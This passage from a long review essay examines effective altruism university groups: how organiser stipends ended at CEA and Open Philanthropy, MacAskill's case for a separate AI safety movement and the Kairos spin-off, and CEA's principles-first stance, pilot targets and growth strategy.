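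That reply addresses students who join purely for the money, who were probably rare anyway. It is a weaker answer to a commenter who worried about sincere organisers. The commenter argued that students who expect better funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general may emphasise AI safety, and then come to believe in it, possibly without noticing, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying things they doubt. If many of them later take jobs in the movement, they will bring the bias with them. The commenter would therefore rather underpay organisers than overpay them.

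Nobody in the discussion offered data on this. A former organiser was "quite certain" they could get CEA money by pretending to prioritise AI safety, but had not tried. At least one student therefore believed funders wanted this, and that belief is enough to create an incentive to pretend, even if it was wrong.

The evidence that pay helps is somewhat better. One organiser had felt guilty about the time they spent on the club, but at least doubled that time once they were paid. They also became more organised about meetings and deadlines. But they thought funders could pay somewhat less without losing anything, so their view is closer to Banerjee's than their disagreement with him suggests. McCurdy had held several part-time jobs at college, and a stipend let her spend that time on her group instead. She opted out of the stipend in her final semester, when she no longer needed the money.

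*Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reviews the autumn 2022 round of CEA's accelerator for new groups, in which 104 of 112 organisers received a stipend. Participants rated stipends among the three most valuable parts of the programme, along with mentoring and the resource guide, though people who had just received money were unlikely to call it useless. CEA also asked what the semester would have been like without the programme as a whole. Of the 20 who answered, 10 said much the same, and 3 said they would not have been organisers at all.

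Those answers suggest that help makes a large difference to a minority. One organiser who ran a group alone later described an Open Philanthropy grant as a "game changer", because combining studies, a job and the group had not seemed possible. Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty. A third replied that hardship was the wrong threshold, and cited a survey in which 56 per cent of full-time UK undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week, almost the same as the 15 hours in the example above. For these students, serious organising competes with a job, and Banerjee's wealthy organisers may be the ones who could afford to do it without pay.

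### How the stipends ended

CEA had doubts about stipends before Banerjee published. In February 2023, Joris and colleagues wrote that stipends should perhaps become opt-in or depend on need. By the time McCurdy replied to Banerjee in August, CEA had made them opt-in and was considering ending them. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organisers had done what it asked. McCurdy was sympathetic to basing stipends on need but thought need was hard to track.

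In late 2023, CEA merged its accelerator into the Organizer Support Program and suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups. In its 2024 review, CEA called this a difficult decision and said the money could have more impact elsewhere. Organisers kept applying, with 123 applications for spring 2024 and 128 for autumn. Students could still seek pay from Open Philanthropy, so these numbers do not show that pay was unnecessary.

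That option closed for most of them at the end of 2024. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would take no new applications from EA groups after 31 December, whether for stipends or for expenses such as food and posters. CEA would handle those groups instead. Open Philanthropy would still fund the expenses of other groups, mainly those focused on AI safety, but it would no longer pay undergraduates to organise any group. It made exceptions for people working full-time on non-EA groups and, after a correction in January 2025, for graduate students who ran them. Students who had applied before the deadline could still receive stipends, generally until the end of the academic year.

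Rose said that small grants to student groups take a lot of work, and that CEA was better placed to fund the groups because it already mentored their organisers. On stipends, Open Philanthropy had the kind of survey evidence Banerjee had asked for. On average, paid organisers reported more motivation, more hours and greater effectiveness. The effect was "not enormous, but it was substantive", and some would not have organised at all without the money. But organisers also reported that other students viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Rose thought it would be better if students who were already explaining unusual ideas did not also have to defend their pay.

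Under Banerjee's proposal, this result justified lowering the stipend rate, since he wanted stipends abolished only if a survey found little or no effect. Open Philanthropy went further than he had asked, although the evidence was more favourable to stipends than he had expected. He was right about how stipends looked on campus but, if the organisers' reports are accurate, wrong to doubt that they led to more work.

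Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. He added that organisers would now have to explain why a club about cost-effectiveness had compromised on it. A commenter, David T, replied that getting more work out of paid organisers does not make paying them cost-effective, particularly if the pay puts off the students they are trying to attract. David T has the better argument. An organiser's main job is to interest other students in altruism, so what those students think of the pay affects how much the grant achieves.

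Another commenter, Jason, asked for an exception so that students in financial need could be paid ordinary campus wages. US funders could judge need from financial aid records, or by asking whether the student was giving up a paid job. The exception would have met most of Banerjee's concerns and partly answers McCurdy's worry about tracking need. It would be harder to apply across the 34 countries where CEA supported organisers in 2024.

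### The rules in 2026

CEA took over the groups but not the stipends. In December 2024, it said it was exploring whether to pay part-time organisers and hoped to publish more by the following summer. Its support programme for autumn 2026 still includes no stipend, though CEA invites students to get in touch if this affects their ability to apply. Its group grants cover books, snacks, venues and similar costs, but not anyone's time, and CEA directs organisers who want a salary to a list of other funders. The default grants are $400 to $1,500 a year for small groups and up to $9,000 for large ones.

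Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its university group programme on 22 July 2025, when it handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It now refers EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, to which it has committed $50 million over two years. It still accepts applications from organisations whose full-time staff run programmes for students. Kairos covers group expenses but offers stipends only to selected graduate students, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025). A notice for the 2026 round, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), gives the same rule.

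Neither CEA nor Kairos offers undergraduates a stipend for running a group. Graduate students can get one from Kairos for running an AI safety group, but not from CEA's standard programmes for running an EA group. Anyone worried that pay biases beliefs can take some comfort that the remaining money goes to groups that state their cause openly.

None of the funders credits Banerjee for these changes. CEA's September 2023 review links to his post, but CEA had suggested opt-in and need-based stipends six months before he wrote it. Rose cited an earlier post by George Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy, to explain how stipends look to other students. Banerjee may have added to the pressure, but the published reasons would make sense without his post.

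## Separate AI safety groups and CEA's changes to campus support

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that he thought AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. Banerjee had not suggested this remedy.

### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill agreed that the group pressure was real and had felt it himself, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that they would be very different if he had ended up in a different social circle. He thought any group would struggle to work out what is true while also trying to change the world. Someone who believes the end of the world is near will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and a source of misinformation at worst.

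He expected the problem to be worse in local groups, because organisers want their group to succeed and can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than students who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. A count of new researchers would include people as successes whether or not they had thought hard about the ideas. Another commenter had asked a few people with AI careers in the movement for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer.

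Like others in the discussion, MacAskill thought leading researchers disagreed more than newcomers supposed. He said most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within ten years usually supported work on other causes too. He considered longtermism far from obvious, and a focus on near-term AI risk even less obvious.

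He favoured separation partly because global health and farm animal welfare had their own movements outside EA, while AI safety had developed largely within it. If AI safety had its own institutions, he argued, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and offering several possible answers. Otherwise he feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA". He wanted more resources for AI safety, but he thought the world would still need EA if AI progress slowed, if AI risk stopped being neglected, or if the case for worrying about it turned out to be wrong.

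### Objections to a split

The commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality shared MacAskill's fear but rejected his solution. They had come to prioritise AI safety by applying EA principles, and thought that pushing the work of people like them outside EA would be "anathema to the movement". They saw EA's early concern about AI as evidence that its methods work, and thought EA should be proud of it. They were happy for people with no interest in EA to build an AI safety movement, but did not want EA to spend its limited money and time on one.

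This is a good reason not to expel anyone, but MacAskill's proposal did not require that. Another commenter said it could mean separate conferences, university groups and local meet-ups. Students could belong to both groups, and the commenter imagined heavy overlap in membership at first, with some divergence over time.

A third commenter worried that a split might make the lack of intellectual diversity worse. They were glad that longtermists and people focused on present-day problems still met at the same events. The reply was that many AI safety people would keep coming to EA conferences.

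People who attend the same conference still may not debate each other. A volunteer at the AVA Summit, a conference for animal advocates, praised its open disagreements, including a panel that turned to whether EA had done animals more harm than good. The volunteer asked why EA Global never put prominent longtermists and their opponents on stage together for an hour. If EA Global does lack such debates, a conference devoted to one cause can have livelier disagreements than one that covers several, and EA groups would need to organise debates whether or not AI safety split off into separate groups.

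Another commenter suspected that the split had come too late, because everything except AI safety already looked like an afterthought. They first claimed that only about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes that weren't longtermist, but accepted that this was wrong after others pointed out that most of the money went to such causes. They then claimed more narrowly that money for building the EA community favoured longtermism. This claim is more relevant to student groups, and CEA's chief executive later gave it some support.

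### How AI safety groups got their own organisation

Students in at least one country were already losing interest in general EA programmes. When Leong (2024) asked organisers in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* how their groups had fared since FTX collapsed, James Herbert of EA Netherlands replied that students at Dutch groups had completed about 291 introductory fellowships in 2022 and 212 in 2023, a fall of 27 per cent. Organisers had told him there was far less interest in EA programmes but a lot in AI safety ones. It is unclear from these figures how much of the fall was due to FTX. Leong mentioned that fewer students in Sydney were coming to campus after the pandemic.

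More recent figures with broader coverage are more encouraging for EA groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports about 650 fellowship graduates in 2024 and 700 in 2025 at groups in CEA's main support programme. Graduates of CEA's online courses rose from 561 to 769. In a comment on the same post, Herbert reported 87 completions of EA Netherlands' introductory programme, but he did not explain whether this covered the same groups as his earlier figures, so it does not establish a further fall.

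CEA began supporting AI safety groups shortly after Banerjee's post, but it was probably not acting on his advice. In its September 2023 review, CEA said it had accepted a few of these groups into its mentoring programme as an experiment and was considering a separate track. That review is the only CEA post that the Forum lists as linking to Banerjee's. In December, Covarrubias (2023) drafted a plan for the work, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, which cited "the extreme growth of public interest" in AI safety.

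In April 2024, CEA advertised for someone to join Agustín Covarrubias in turning the project into an independent organisation. It thought AI safety groups needed more specialised support, and had early evidence that some methods borrowed from EA groups did not suit them. It also argued that these groups were "not inherently linked to EA", so an independent organisation could reach organisers with no connection to the movement. CEA did not mention Banerjee or MacAskill.

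Covarrubias, who posts as agucova, introduced the new organisation as Kairos on 25 October 2024. A few days later the Centre for Effective Altruism confirmed that it had incubated and spun off Kairos, partly so that it could "remain focused on principles-first EA groups". MacAskill had given a similar reason, and McCurdy had written under Banerjee's post that she found many of his points compelling, so his comment may have influenced the decision. But CEA's published reasons were mostly practical, and growing demand from AI safety groups would be enough to explain the spin-off.

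Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which mentors and funds people who run AI safety groups, has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). Kairos also runs SPAR, a research training programme that received 6,000 applications in its latest round, and a residency for people who want to work on AI safety outside research. Its staff grew from three in January 2026 to 12 when it announced its new funding later that year. It plans to start groups at more top universities and pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups.

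Kairos measures its success partly by counting recruits. It identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after joining its programmes. MacAskill thought a similar measure was too easy to track. A club that names its cause avoids Banerjee's complaint about false neutrality, but its members may still accept its views without examining them closely. The most promising participants also have little time to reconsider. Kairos now estimates that they start making a difference within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once assumed, and it has seen people drop out of university to do so.

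People in separate AI safety groups can agree on the cause and still disagree about how to pursue it. One commenter asked how Kairos would avoid training people whose safety work helps AI companies move faster. An organiser who knew its programmes replied that Kairos helps participants judge such questions, including whether to work at those companies. The first commenter still wanted a robust programme for encouraging people to leave if they thought they were making things worse. An AI safety group that cares about how its members reason also needs to be open to members deciding to leave.

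Kairos is also testing a database for organisations to share information about promising candidates. Kairos promises that candidates can see everything in their profiles and opt out. This is a clear improvement on the practice described in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, where organisers logged private conversations without asking.

### What CEA means by "principles-first"

CEA's new chief executive, Zachary Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, set out four principles for the movement:

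- Scope sensitivity, which means that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten.
- Scout mindset, which means trying to find the truth instead of defending one's own ideas.
- Impartiality towards those who need help, including people far away, animals and future generations.
- Recognition of trade-offs, because time and money are limited.

Robinson argued that a community built on these principles can change its priorities as the world changes, and can attract people who would ignore a campaign for any single cause. He was one of them; a friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, which he saw as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. He took it seriously only after working at Open Philanthropy and spending many hours with people who shared his principles but disagreed about causes. His story supports the commenter's fear that a split would stop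 such people from meeting.

Robinson wrote that CEA had historically taken this approach and that he expected no big changes, so it was not a response to Banerjee. A commenter under Robinson's post called the principles "handwavey" and said that repeating them gave little reason to expect improvement. The criticism is fair for the principle about trade-offs, which everyone faces with or without it, but scout mindset is more demanding because a group can fail at it.

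Robinson acknowledged that CEA's own work favoured some causes over others. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the main-stage content covered several causes or none in particular. Of the rest, 64 per cent concerned existential risk, or about 43 per cent of the total. He expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention.

One reason Robinson gave was that most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team that focuses on risks from emerging technologies. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on, say, a conference purely about animal welfare. This supports the commenter's claim that money for community building leaned towards longtermism. Another reason was that CEA partly defers to people in senior roles. Robinson worried that this created an echo chamber, in which surveys of a leaders' meeting could justify more emphasis on existential risk,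 and CEA would then invite more people who work on it to the next meeting. Banerjee had described much the same cycle among undergraduates.

### The pilot and its targets

In July 2024, CEA started a pilot that gave extra support to groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The 15 organisers who took part got a summer mentor, a place at the August planning retreat and a workshop on what to do with students after the fellowship. CEA was putting more effort into the kind of group Banerjee had criticised, but it did not present the pilot as a response to him.

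The CEA Groups Team and colleagues set targets for each group to reach by the 2026–27 academic year. The table compares these targets with the combined results that Li and colleagues published for all the pilot groups. Li and colleagues did not say how many groups there were in 2025, so the last column assumes there were still ten.

| Measure | Yearly target per group | All groups, 2024 | All groups, 2025 | Average per group, 2025 |
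|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship graduates | 50 or more | 113 | 235 | 23.5 |
| Highly engaged people | 8 or more | 36 | 84 | 8.4 |
| Members attending EA conferences | 15 to 20 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Both published totals more than doubled. On average, the groups may already have reached the target for highly engaged people with less than half the fellowship graduates CEA was aiming for. The comparison is rough, because the target covers only new people who take significant actions, and some groups may be much weaker than the average.

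These targets partly recreate the problem that MacAskill described. They are better than a count of AI safety researchers, since a student who goes into global health counts equally. But a student who defers to friends also counts the same as one who has worked through the arguments, and *Bad Omens* blamed organisers' bad behaviour on the same measure, "highly engaged" members. CEA did set a goal for good epistemic norms, but it asked for only "at least two groups" to be exemplary in both these norms and community building, while the numerical targets apply to all ten.

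CEA anticipated some of this. It did not want organisers to "naively optimize" for the targets, which covered only some of the things it cared about, and it expected to revise them. This is sensible advice, but a student with a target to reach by summer may not follow it. CEA could check by asking a sample of the highly engaged members for the best case against their chosen cause, a question it already asks when it interviews organisers.

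In a footnote, CEA acknowledged that overzealous organisers had been a problem in the past but added, "We are just pretty far from that world right now." The early figures make this believable. According to Joris P, who led the university groups team, two of the pilot groups had received no fellowship applications in autumn 2023, so they had no applicants to pressure. But average applications per group then rose from 14 to 32 in a year, and CEA can rely less on that reassurance as the pilot attracts more students.

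In 2025 the pilot groups had about 36 highly engaged members for every 100 fellowship graduates, compared with about 39 for groups in CEA's main programme. This is mildly reassuring, because the pilot groups seem to have grown by attracting more students, not by converting an unusually large share of them. CEA has not published which causes these members chose or how many changed their minds.

### Growth and its critics

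CEA put growth aside in 2024 while it hired staff and cut costs. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) then made growth the centre of CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, alongside a better public image for EA and a wider range of funders. They were "wary of goodharting" and listed damage to the community's epistemic norms among the risks. Jessica McCurdy, who leads the work on growth, told organisers that the new strategy was not a reason to change their plans, and warned that trying to grow too much can undermine a group's own goals.

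CEA aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 per cent in 2025 and achieved 20 to 25 per cent at every level of engagement it tracks. *Building sustainable momentum*, its progress report on the year, lists the revival of Stanford's group among the results. For 2026 CEA chose a goal of 10 to 15 per cent, lower than the growth it achieved in 2025, to leave time for improving its programmes. From 2027 it wants to focus on the number of people who make significant contributions, for example by changing careers.

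A former member of CEA's groups team argued in 2026 that this strategy conflicts with open truth-seeking. The critic ran a CEA programme that funded local groups from 2018 to 2021 and judged them mainly by whether members took jobs that looked impactful, which the critic now considers a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice, and they had a reason to favour jobs that CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited the member. The critic also argued that recruitment strengthens selection, because people who already share EA's outlook are the easiest to engage. The critic thought that if the aim is to move people into AI safety, it is more honest to recruit for that directly, which is close to MacAskill's view.

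The argument about career advice is the best part of this criticism because the person making it set the incentive and describes how it worked. It applies less directly to CEA's current count of career changes, which uses public LinkedIn data and covers the whole organisation, but an organiser at a pilot university has targets for a single group.

The critic's complaint about public image is weaker. Robinson and Howie want "honest and positive" messages about EA, and the critic asked what happens when the truth is not positive. The critic also thought CEA treated the FTX scandal as damage to EA's brand, when the deeper problem was whether EA deserved people's trust. These are fair questions, but Robinson had already written publicly about echo chambers, conflicts of interest and his funders' influence, topics that an organisation that cared only about its image would have avoided.

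One commenter disagreed that EA was losing its openness, writing that long-standing members still discussed how to do the most good, but away from the Forum and local groups. The commenter accepted that people now spent less time on open-ended debate and thought this reasonable if transformative AI may arrive soon. That may justify spending less time on debate for people who have already had it, but students in an introductory fellowship are considering these questions for the first time.
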